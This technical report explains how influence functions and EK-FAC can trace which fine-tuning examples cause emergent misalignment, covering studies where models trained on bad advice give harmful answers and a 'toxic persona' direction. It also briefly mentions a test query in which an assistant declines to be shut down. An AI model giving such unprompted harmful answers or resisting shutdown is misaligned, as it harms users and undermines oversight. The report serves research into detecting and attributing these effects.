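# Using influence functions to trace broad behavioral shifts in fine-tuned language models

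## What are influence functions, and what would they explain about a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further, usually on a few thousand examples of one narrow task. Sometimes this makes the model behave worse in areas the examples didn't cover. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on bad career advice might start recommending crimes. The people who trained it will want to know which examples caused the change.

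Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given model behavior. Influence functions are one method. They estimate, without retraining the model, how a measured behavior would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The idea comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) scaled it to language models with 52 billion weights.

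### A model that goes bad on career advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a broad behavioral shift. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on a single pass through 5,900 career questions, each with a wrong or unsafe answer. They then asked the model 44 questions, hardly any of them about careers, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to put out a pan of burning oil, and whether one can go scuba diving without training. They collected ten answers to each question. An LLM judge, a second language model with written scoring instructions, rated every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fit human values, and anything under 3 counted as misaligned. The judge rated more than 95% of the answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and about 45% as misaligned afterwards.

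Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) then produced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning on 6,000 wrong answers in any one of eight fields, from car repair to mathematics. Correct answers to the same questions did not produce it, so fine-tuning alone does not cause it. Large models seem to be susceptible too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

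*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this effect from an older, more familiar one, in which fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The career model, by contrast, gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the questions and the judge that produced them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that Betley's insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. Surface features of the data also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but most of the apparent repair was an artifact of response length.

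Most of these experiments freeze the model's own weights and train a LoRA adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. The adapter's rank is the width of the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it, like the one Paulo and colleagues used, has 262,144. An even smaller adapter can be enough to produce misalignment. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, put a rank-1 adapter on a single layer of a 14-billion-weight model, trained it on an even mix of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and got 28.5% misaligned answers.

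### Personas and concept directions

The leading explanation for why bad career advice would affect a model's answers about burning oil involves personas. A persona is a set of traits that a model shows together across many topics, much as a cynical character in a novel is cynical about everything.

Wang and colleagues searched for personas inside GPT-4o. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space that tracks a trait is called a concept direction, or a persona vector if the trait belongs to a persona. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate directions, to find which directions became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The direction that controlled misalignment most strongly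 was, in ordinary text, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona." Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

In their account, pretraining on a vast amount of text leaves a model with many personas, some of them nasty. Fine-tuning on wrong career advice strengthens a nasty persona because doing so makes that advice more probable, which lowers the training loss (the number that training pushes down). The persona's other traits get stronger too.

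Nadaf supplies the best causal evidence for this. Before any bad fine-tuning, he gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious, and took the difference in activations. He repeated this over many texts to get a small set of directions, then removed those directions from the activations throughout a fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, he tested only one model, and removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behavior that the training data taught, so the experiment doesn't separate that behavior from the broad shift. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalizes so widely, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes.

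If the persona account is roughly right, the training examples to look for are those that shift the model most toward the persona, and these may not resemble the questions on which the model later misbehaves. An influence ranking could find them, but it would not explain why they have this effect. Paulo and colleagues had a ranking that worked and still could not convincingly explain what its top examples had in common.

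### Why not simply retrain?

The most direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, train again, and see what changed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that this takes one training run per example, which would be 5,900 runs for the career model. Even that would not be enough, because two runs on identical data give different models when the adapter starts from different random numbers and the data comes in a different order. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each filtered dataset they tested, and at that rate the career model would need 70,800 runs.

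And the effect of any single example is probably far too small to distinguish from noise in a few hundred judged answers. They could remove a random fifth of the data, 1,180 examples, and barely change the misalignment rate.

### The derivation

Influence functions avoid this by using calculus to estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps.

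Write θ for the weights in training (for the career model, only those of the adapter), N for the number of examples, and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z. Training looks for the θ that minimizes the average loss:

J(θ) = (1/N) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and minimize J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ) instead. The best weights depend on ε, so call them θ(ε). The model one actually has is θ(0). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, which gives

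∇J(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. This equation holds for every small ε, so one can differentiate it with respect to ε and the result is still zero. At ε = 0 that leaves

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. Solving for the change in the weights:

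dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A list of changes to millions of weights is not much use to anyone. So pick a measurement f(θ), a differentiable number that captures the behavior in question on some query, meaning a prompt and answer or a set of them. By the chain rule,

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

and this number is the influence of z on f.

The rightmost factor, the training gradient ∇L(z, θ), is the direction that makes the model fit z worse. The minus sign reverses it, because giving z more weight makes the model fit z better. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights. The weights move little in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving further would raise the loss on the rest of the data, and they move more where the loss is flat. A push of size 1 along a direction with curvature 100 moves the weights by 0.01, while the same push along a direction with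 curvature 0.01 moves them by 100. The query gradient ∇f(θ) gives how much the measurement responds to movement in each direction. Leaving out the Hessian gives the gradient dot product, a score that takes less compute but treats steep and flat directions the same.

The formula can be checked on a model with one weight, θ. If the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², the best θ is the mean, 4. The Hessian is 1, so the influence of z on θ is z − θ, which is 6 for the number 10. Removing an example means setting ε = −1/N, here −1/5, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower the mean by 1.2. It actually drops by 1.5, to 2.5. The prediction is off because the formula assumes a tiny change, and the 10 is a fifth of the data. With 5,900 numbers, the prediction would be off by less than 0.02%.

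The sign convention differs between papers. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) omit the minus sign from the formula in *TRAK*, and Kowal and colleagues include it in one equation and drop it in the next. This report keeps the minus sign, so a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the measurement, f. If f tracks misalignment, the examples with large positive scores are the ones suspected of contributing to it. If f is the loss on a good answer, a positive score means the example makes the model worse at giving that answer, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain. The log-probability of an answer is minus its loss, so swapping one for the other reverses the ranking.

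For f, researchers use a differentiable proxy for the misalignment rate, such as the log-probability of misaligned answers or the activation of a concept direction. They cannot use the rate itself because a judge's verdict on a finished answer has no gradient.

To compute influences, one applies H⁻¹ to the query gradient once and then takes the dot product of the result with each training gradient. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so the calculation is possible only with approximations such as EK-FAC, which stores each layer's curvature as two small matrices plus re-estimated eigenvalues.

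### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither assumption holds for a fine-tuned language model. The model has far more weights than the data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit equally well, and H may have no inverse. Training of the career model also stopped on schedule after one pass through its data, whether or not the loss had leveled off. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and along those directions the formula predicts weight changes with the wrong sign.

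The change in weight must also be tiny, such as deleting one example out of 5,900. Deleting a fifth of the examples is a large change, and we can estimate its effect only by adding up the individual scores, which assumes that no example's effect depends on the others.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this. Earlier studies had found that influence functions poorly matched the results of actual retraining, and in 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues responded by redefining what influence functions estimate. Their version starts from the trained weights, whether or not they are at an optimum, and adjusts them to fit z better, with one penalty for changing the model's outputs on the training data and another for moving the weights far. This problem is well defined even if there is no unique optimum or training stopped before reaching one. The formula has the same form, but the Gauss-Newton Hessian,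 a substitute that never has negative eigenvalues, replaces H, and a positive number λ, called the damping, is added to every eigenvalue.

Grosse and colleagues test their scores against this local nudge, and leave open how well the nudge captures what happens in training. They expect it to miss large reorganizations inside a network. A change of persona builds up over a whole fine-tuning run, and we can't tell from the formula whether it is close enough to a local nudge, so we have to test the rankings.

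### How to judge a ranking

The filter-and-retrain test is the most direct. Researchers remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model, and compare its behavior with that of a model retrained after removing the same number of examples at random. Removing the highest-ranked examples should weaken the behavior, and removing the lowest-ranked should strengthen it. Paulo and colleagues ran this test on the career data, and removing examples by score shifted the behavior more than random removal did in both directions.

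Redundancy in the training data weakens this test. Epifano deleted a random quarter of his bad medical rows (1,712 of 6,849), and the misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to 26.8%, a drop that was indistinguishable from zero across three training runs. If the remaining rows are enough to produce the misalignment, the test can show little effect even for a perfect ranking. The test also covers only the top and bottom of the ranking.

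Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, which tests how well influence scores predict the results of retraining. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the measurement, then take the actual measurement from the retrained model. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements, averaged over queries. It is 1 when the predictions order the subsets perfectly and around 0 when they are useless. On four image datasets, Zhu and Cangelosi got scores between 0.43 and 0.50 for influence functions.

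This test requires many training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, with several runs for each to reduce the effect of random variation, which lowers the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For an ordinary correlation, the measured value is the true value divided by √(1 + s/R), where R is the number of runs per subset and s is the ratio of noise to signal. For a small image classifier, s was 3.43, so with five runs per subset a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as about 0.39. For GPT-2, an early and small language model, s was 0.39 and the loss is slight. By estimating the noise and correcting for it, they matched the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

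Even without noise, the linear datamodeling score has two limitations. It evaluates sums of single-example scores, so it penalizes a method that captures how examples act in combination. In one experiment in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a method's direct predictions for combinations of training groups correlated with the outcomes at 0.164, but its linear datamodeling score was 0.031. The score is also a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure magnitude. A method could order every subset correctly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much misalignment a deletion would remove.

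Testing whether a method recovers known labels takes relatively little compute, since it needs no retraining beyond the model under study. Kowal and colleagues mix equal numbers of bad and good examples, rank them all, and check whether the bad ones rank highest. A common summary is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad example outranks a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

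A method that is better at identifying bad training examples isn't necessarily better at finding the ones that drive a behavior. On an even mix of good and bad advice, Paulo and colleagues found that WildGuard, an off-the-shelf classifier for harmful text, identified the bad examples with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence scores computed with EK-FAC. When they filtered the data by each method and retrained, the influence scores did at least as well. In the original career data, all 5,900 answers are bad, so a ranking can't be tested by how well it separates bad from good. Only retraining can show whether it has found the answers that drive the behavior.

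## How does EK-FAC estimate influence in a model with billions of weights?

The influence formula uses the inverse Hessian only to multiply the query gradient, but the Hessian is still too large to invert directly. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it has about 280 trillion entries and would fill more than a petabyte. Inverting it would take about 5 × 10²¹ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights. A model with seven billion weights has enough for about 400 such matrices. Fine-tuning only an adapter doesn't solve the problem, because the Hessian of a rank-32 adapter for that matrix still has 69 billion entries.

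### Iterative solvers

One can multiply the Hessian by a vector without ever writing the Hessian down, at a cost similar to that of computing a gradient. Koh and Liang relied on this in 2017. They used an algorithm called LiSSA, which finds H⁻¹v for a query gradient v by starting from a guess x and correcting it over and over:

x ← x − α(Hx − v)

Here α is a small step size, and each step estimates Hx from a random batch of training data. The corrections become zero when Hx = v, which means x = H⁻¹v.

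This method can need too many steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that α has to stay below 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the steepest direction has curvature 100 and a flat one has curvature 0.01, α must be below 0.01, and each step removes less than a ten-thousandth of the remaining error in the flat direction. After 1,000 steps, over 90% of the original error remains. This matters because the inverse Hessian magnifies the flat directions most.

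LiSSA can therefore need thousands of steps, and its result applies to only one query. If each of the career model's 440 test answers were a separate query, LiSSA would have to run 440 times. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to before 2023 were image models with 300 million weights.

Researchers use EK-FAC to approximate the curvature in a form they can invert directly, without an iterative loop. They fit the approximation once per model and reuse it for every query.

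### The Gauss-Newton Hessian

LiSSA settles down only if every eigenvalue is positive, and the Hessian of a fine-tuned model can have negative ones. Grosse and colleagues therefore work with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, set out what this substitution discards. The weights determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. Curvature can arise at either stage, so the Hessian is a sum of two parts, H = G + R, with

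G = (1/N) · Σ Uᵢᵀ Cᵢ Uᵢ

Uᵢ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the weights, and Cᵢ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses, Cᵢ has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either. R adds up the curvature of each output with respect to the weights, multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. Dropping R means treating the network as linear around its current weights.

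A network with one weight, θ, shows the difference between the Hessian H and G. Let its output be θ², its target 5, and its loss ½(θ² − 5)². At θ = 1, the output has slope 2 and the loss has curvature 1 in the output, so G = 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The output's curvature in θ is 2 and the error is 1 − 5 = −4, so R = 2 × (−4) = −8. The Hessian is H = G + R = −4, and dividing the gradient by it would move the weight in the wrong direction. At θ = √5, the error is zero, so R is zero and H equals G. In general, H and G are close when the model fits its data well. A language model can't predict text perfectly, so some of R usually remains.

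### What the score then estimates

Using G changes the question that the score answers. The redefinition by Bae and colleagues, with its two penalties for moving away from the trained weights, goes by the name of the proximal Bregman response. Write θˢ for the weights at which training stopped. The response is the change in the weights that minimize

(1/N) · Σ D(uᵢ(θ), uᵢ(θˢ)) + ε · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

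as ε grows from zero. The middle term gives example z its extra weight, and the last penalizes movement of the weights. D, a Bregman divergence, penalizes changes in the outputs uᵢ. It is the change in the loss minus the change that a straight line, drawn at the current outputs, would predict. For a language model, D works out to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here between the model's old and new predictions of the next token.

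D is zero at the current outputs and never negative, so θˢ is the minimum when ε = 0, no matter where training happened to stop. The earlier derivation then goes through: set the slope to zero and differentiate with respect to ε. Subtracting the straight line has removed the slope of the loss in each output, and that slope was what multiplied R. Only G is left:

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is the damping.

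Bae and colleagues split the error of influence functions into five sources. The three that accounted for most of the error came from assuming that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. The new definition avoids these assumptions, but it doesn't bring the scores closer to the results of retraining.

### From one huge matrix to two small ones

G is as large as H, so it needs approximating too. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse designed in 2015 to speed up training, approximates G in two steps.

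The first step ignores all interactions between layers. This splits G into separate blocks, one for each weight matrix, that can each be inverted on their own. The influence score also becomes a sum with one term per layer, so researchers can see where in the network an influence acts. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly across the layers on average, but the most abstract connections between training text and query were concentrated in the middle layers.

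The second step compresses each block. Take a layer with weight matrix W, M inputs and P outputs. On a given token it receives activations a and computes s = Wa. Write g for the gradient of the log-probability with respect to s. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is gᵢ · aⱼ, so the gradient for the whole matrix is the table g aᵀ. Unrolled into one long column, this table is a ⊗ g, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. It replaces each entry of the first factor with that entry times a full copy of the second. The layer's block of G is the average, written E, of this column times its own transpose:

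G_layer = E[a aᵀ ⊗ g gᵀ]

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

G_layer ≈ E[a aᵀ] ⊗ E[g gᵀ] = A ⊗ S

A is the covariance of the activations, an M by M matrix, and S is the covariance of the gradients, a P by P matrix. Unlike ordinary covariances, they are computed without subtracting the mean. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, A and S together have 33.6 million entries, compared with 280 trillion for the full block. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so inverting the two small matrices is enough. The same steps work for a LoRA adapter, because each of its two thin matrices is a linear layer with its own inputs and outputs.

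The compression is exact if activations and gradients are independent, but in a real network they aren't. Hong and colleagues give the example of weights that rarely activate and also rarely receive large gradients, a link that K-FAC can't represent.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018, repairs part of this damage. It starts by splitting A and S into eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions, and eigenvalues, which measure the size of each matrix along them:

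A = Q_A Λ_A Q_Aᵀ and S = Q_S Λ_S Q_Sᵀ

Each eigenvector of A ⊗ S pairs an input direction from A with an output direction from S. K-FAC takes the curvature along such a pair to be the product of the two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the pairs but measures the curvature along them directly. In a second pass over the data, one rotates each gradient into the new directions and averages the squares:

Λᵢⱼ = E[(Q_Sᵀ g aᵀ Q_A)ᵢⱼ²]

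That gives one number per weight. To apply the damped inverse to a query gradient V, arranged in the same shape as W, one rotates it, divides each entry by its own eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates back:

(G_layer + λI)⁻¹ V ≈ Q_S [(Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ⊘ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ

The symbol ⊘ means division entry by entry. The final step is the dot product with each training gradient, as before.

### A layer with four weights

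We can do all of this by hand for a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the data contain two equally common kinds of token. The first has activations (2, 2) and gradient (1, 0). The second has activations (1, −1) and gradient (0, 2).

Averaging a aᵀ over the two kinds gives A, with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 4, and along (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Averaging g gᵀ gives S, with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 2), so its eigenvectors point along output 1 and output 2, with eigenvalues 0.5 and 2. K-FAC multiplies each eigenvalue of A by each eigenvalue of S.

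EK-FAC uses the actual gradients. The first kind of token has a gradient table with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), which lies entirely along the pair "(1, 1) to output 1" and has squared length 8. Half the tokens are of this kind, so the average squared length along that pair is 4 over all tokens. The second kind has rows (0, 0) and (2, −2), which lie along "(1, −1) to output 2", and the average there is also 4. The other two pairs receive no gradient.

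| Direction | K-FAC eigenvalue | EK-FAC eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to output 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, −1) to output 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to output 2 | 8 | 0 |
| (1, −1) to output 2 | 2 | 4 |

K-FAC puts its highest curvature on a combination that never occurs in the data.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the query gradient is 1 for all four weights and λ is 1. Add two training examples, X and Y, too rare to affect the averages. X has a loss gradient with rows (−1, −1) and (0, 0), so training on it pushes along "(1, 1) to output 1". Y has rows (0, 0) and (−1, −1) and pushes along "(1, 1) to output 2". The gradient dot product scores both at 2. K-FAC and EK-FAC each divide that score by their eigenvalue plus λ. K-FAC ranks X first, with 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67 for X and 2/(8 + 1) = 0.22 for Y. EK-FAC gives X 2/(4 + 1) = 0.40 and Y 2/(0 + 1) = 2, which puts Y first.

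EK-FAC is exact here because each token's gradient lies along a single pair of directions. In a real layer, the gradients spread over many pairs, so the true eigenvectors differ from EK-FAC's. Re-estimating the eigenvalues can't correct the eigenvectors.

### Sampled labels and summed tokens

To compute the gradient g in these formulas, one runs the model on training text, samples a next token from the model's own prediction, and takes the gradient as if that token were the correct answer, instead of the actual next token used in training. For a model that outputs probabilities, averaging the squares of these gradients gives exactly G, without computing second derivatives.

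Suppose the model gives some token a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If we sample the next token from the model's predictions, the squared gradient is 0.01 when we draw that token and 0.81 when we don't, so its average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature. The real next token would also give either 0.01 or 0.81, but those values average to 0.09 only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right on its training data. The two may well not match after several passes over a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

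K-FAC's derivation covers only a single table of the form g aᵀ, but the gradient of a 200-token answer is the sum of 200 such tables. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the curvature of the sum is 200 times that of one token. If they all point in the same direction, it is 40,000 (200²) times as large. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammar are closer to the first case and directions related to topic are closer to the second, so no single correction factor would work. They fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, then re-estimate the eigenvalues from the full summed gradients. The loss must also be summed over tokens, not averaged, for the sampled labels to give G.

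This could matter for personas, because a persona presumably affects a whole answer, much as a topic does. If so, plain K-FAC would underestimate the curvature in persona directions and overstate influence along them. EK-FAC's second pass would correct for this.

### How close the scores come to their target

Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC against the proximal Bregman response on small networks, where they could compute the response by minimizing its objective with an ordinary optimizer. They used several regression datasets and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they correlated the estimated influences of 500 random training examples with the measured responses, then averaged the correlations over ten test examples. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, and both beat the gradient dot product on every dataset.

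They then repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million weights, using five queries, including one about inflation and one in which an assistant declines to be shut down. At this size they could only approximate the response, using many optimizer steps. The methods ranked in the same order as before. For ten queries, EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA, even counting the time spent fitting it. The training texts that EK-FAC ranked highest shared words with the query, while those that the gradient dot product ranked highest had no noticeable relation to it.

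This is good evidence that these crude approximations preserve most of what the damped Gauss-Newton formula would give. It is weaker evidence that they rank the most influential texts correctly, because a random 500 out of millions of pretraining texts will contain few, if any, of those. This matters less for a fine-tuning set the size of the career data.

### Does better curvature give better attribution?

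A more accurate approximation of the curvature doesn't necessarily give scores that predict retraining better, since even the exact formula rests on doubtful assumptions. To test whether it does, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, which let them compute the full Hessian and then add the approximations one at a time. For each setting, they retrained 50 times on each of 100 random halves of the data, for 5,000 runs in total, and calculated the linear datamodeling score.

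More accurate curvature approximations gave better attribution. The full Hessian scored higher than the Gauss-Newton Hessian or tied with it, followed by the block-diagonal approximation, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows results for eight-layer networks after 10 and 1,000 passes over the data. Each column breaks down the total difference between the full Hessian and K-FAC.

| Approximation added | Curvature error, 10 passes | Lost score, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | Lost score, 1,000 passes |
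|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton Hessian | 3.5% | 71.6% | 0.04% | 5.2% |
| One block per layer | 6.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% | 47.0% |
| EK-FAC | 29.6% | −2.3% | 50.7% | 8.7% |
| K-FAC's uncorrected eigenvalues | 60.2% | 17.6% | 41.0% | 39.2% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's eigenvalues cause most of the curvature error and most of the loss in attribution score, but their results support the first claim better than the second. The uncorrected eigenvalues caused more than half of the curvature error in five of the eight settings. Across all eight, they caused 18% to 46% of the lost score, and they were the largest single cause in only two. Early in training, most of the loss came from replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, even though that step added little to the curvature error. Training a small network from scratch for 10 passes isn't much like fine-tuning a finished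 language model for one, so it is hard to say which of these results is the better guide to fine-tuning.

Evidence from language models is less favorable to the eigenvalue correction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They wrote filters to find the training sentences that contain each of four grammatical patterns, such as reflexive pronouns. They took pairs like "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" and ranked training sentences by how much more each one favored the correct version. To make sure the model had learned the answer from the pattern's own sentences, they kept only pairs that a model trained without those sentences got wrong.

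Sindlinger and colleagues found that, on average, 56.1% of the top ten sentences contained the right pattern with EK-FAC and 55.9% with K-FAC. With a tenth of the damping, the figures were 55.4% and 55.0%. On a smaller sample, the two methods' rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher. The team decided that EK-FAC's correction wasn't worth a second pass over the data and used K-FAC for their main results. Plain gradient similarity, which leaves out curvature, was the weakest of their three influence methods on every pattern.

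These results don't necessarily conflict. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length and compressed it to a short vector by random projection, which may blur the differences that the correction makes. Their measure is also coarser, since it records whether a sentence contains a pattern rather than the effect of removing it. Damping is another likely reason for the difference. Hong and colleagues used none, though they discarded the smallest eigenvalues. In the four-weight layer above, raising the damping term λ from 1 to 100 puts all four K-FAC and EK-FAC scores between 0.018 and 0.020, so the reversal almost disappears.

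### Refining EK-FAC with iterative steps

EK-FAC has a fixed error that no amount of extra computing removes, while LiSSA gets as close to the damped Gauss-Newton answer as one is willing to wait for. ASTRA, the method that Wang, Nguyen and colleagues propose, combines them. It runs LiSSA's corrections but passes each through the EK-FAC inverse first:

x ← x − α(P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)x − v]

P is EK-FAC's approximation of G. If x starts at 0 and α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. The EK-FAC inverse enlarges the corrections in flat directions and shrinks them in steep ones, so convergence in the flat directions is no longer so much slower. ASTRA needed 200 to 300 steps per query. It was also easier to tune than LiSSA, because the same step size worked on all four datasets used to compare the two solvers, while LiSSA's best step size varied by a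 factor of 100.

They tested ASTRA in seven settings, from small regression networks to GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA raised the linear datamodeling score in almost all of them, to around 0.5 in many cases. Averaging the influence scores of several models trained with different random seeds often raised the datamodeling score to 0.6. The largest gain was on a convolutional network for images, where the datamodeling score after averaging was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. That gain probably won't carry over to language models, because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers that it doesn't need for a language model's linear ones.

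Much of the improvement came from flat directions. On two image datasets, the researchers computed scores using only directions above a given curvature. The more flat directions they left out, the worse the scores predicted the results of retraining. The solver converged in the steep directions first, and the predictions kept improving as it converged in the flatter ones.

Even perfect curvature would leave substantial error. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and compared several attribution methods over 50 queries. EK-FAC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.257. MAGIC, which differentiates exactly through every step of the training run, scored 0.983. MAGIC also adds up first-order effects of single examples, so adding them up can't explain EK-FAC's lower score in this experiment. Part of the gap may be because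 MAGIC follows one particular run, including the order of its data, which EK-FAC ignores.

A method called SOURCE falls in between, with a score of 0.387. It splits the training run into a few segments and approximates the curvature in each much as EK-FAC does. It outperforms EK-FAC because it accounts for the path that training took, which a better estimate of the curvature at the final weights can't capture.

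## How does the choice of damping change the ranking?

EK-FAC estimates one eigenvalue for every weight, and many of these estimates are close to zero. Computing an influence score involves dividing by them, which turns a small error in an eigenvalue into a large error in the score. Damping prevents this by adding a constant λ to every eigenvalue. But λ also determines how much directions with small eigenvalues contribute to the score, so it can change which training examples rank first.

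In the rotated directions that EK-FAC uses, an influence score is a simple sum. Write q for the query gradient, t for the training gradient and σ for the eigenvalues. Leaving out the minus sign, the score is

Σ qᵢ tᵢ / (σᵢ + λ)

A direction with curvature 10λ keeps 91% of its undamped contribution, one with curvature λ keeps half, and one with curvature λ/10 keeps 9%. The multiplier never exceeds 1/λ, however flat the direction is.

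If λ is far larger than every eigenvalue, every denominator is about λ, so the score is roughly the gradient dot product divided by λ. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so very heavy damping amounts to ignoring curvature.

### A ranking that flips

Suppose a model has two directions, a steep one with eigenvalue 1 and a flat one with eigenvalue 0.01. The query gradient is (1, 0.2), so the measurement responds five times as strongly to the steep direction. Training example X has gradient (1, 0), which lies along the steep direction, and example Y has gradient (0, 1), which lies along the flat one. With damping λ, X scores 1/(1 + λ) and Y scores 0.2/(0.01 + λ).

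| λ | Score of X | Score of Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20.0 | Y |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 18.2 | Y |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 | Y |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | X |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0020 | X |

The two scores are equal when 0.01 + λ = 0.2(1 + λ), which gives λ ≈ 0.24. Below that value, how far the weights can move along the flat direction matters more than the weak response to that direction.

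The gradient of a real training example has components along millions of directions, so different pairs of examples swap places in the ranking at different values of λ. More pairs swap when the examples differ more in how they divide their gradients between steep and flat directions. If they all divided them the same way, changing λ would hardly affect the ranking.

### Damping as a penalty on moving the weights

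In the proximal Bregman response, the quantity that damped influence functions estimate, λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Along one direction, giving an example extra weight ε means choosing the movement x that minimizes

ε · t · x + ½σx² + ½λx²

The middle term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on its training data, and the last term penalizes any change to the weights. The best x is −εt/(σ + λ), the same division as before. A small λ allows large changes to the weights as long as the outputs on the training data stay nearly the same, while a large λ keeps the weight changes small, and the penalty on output changes then has little effect.

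So the choice of λ partly determines what the scores estimate. Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC agrees with the proximal Bregman response, but this agreement can't show that their λ was a sensible choice, because the response contains the same λ. Testing that choice requires comparing the scores with the results of retraining.

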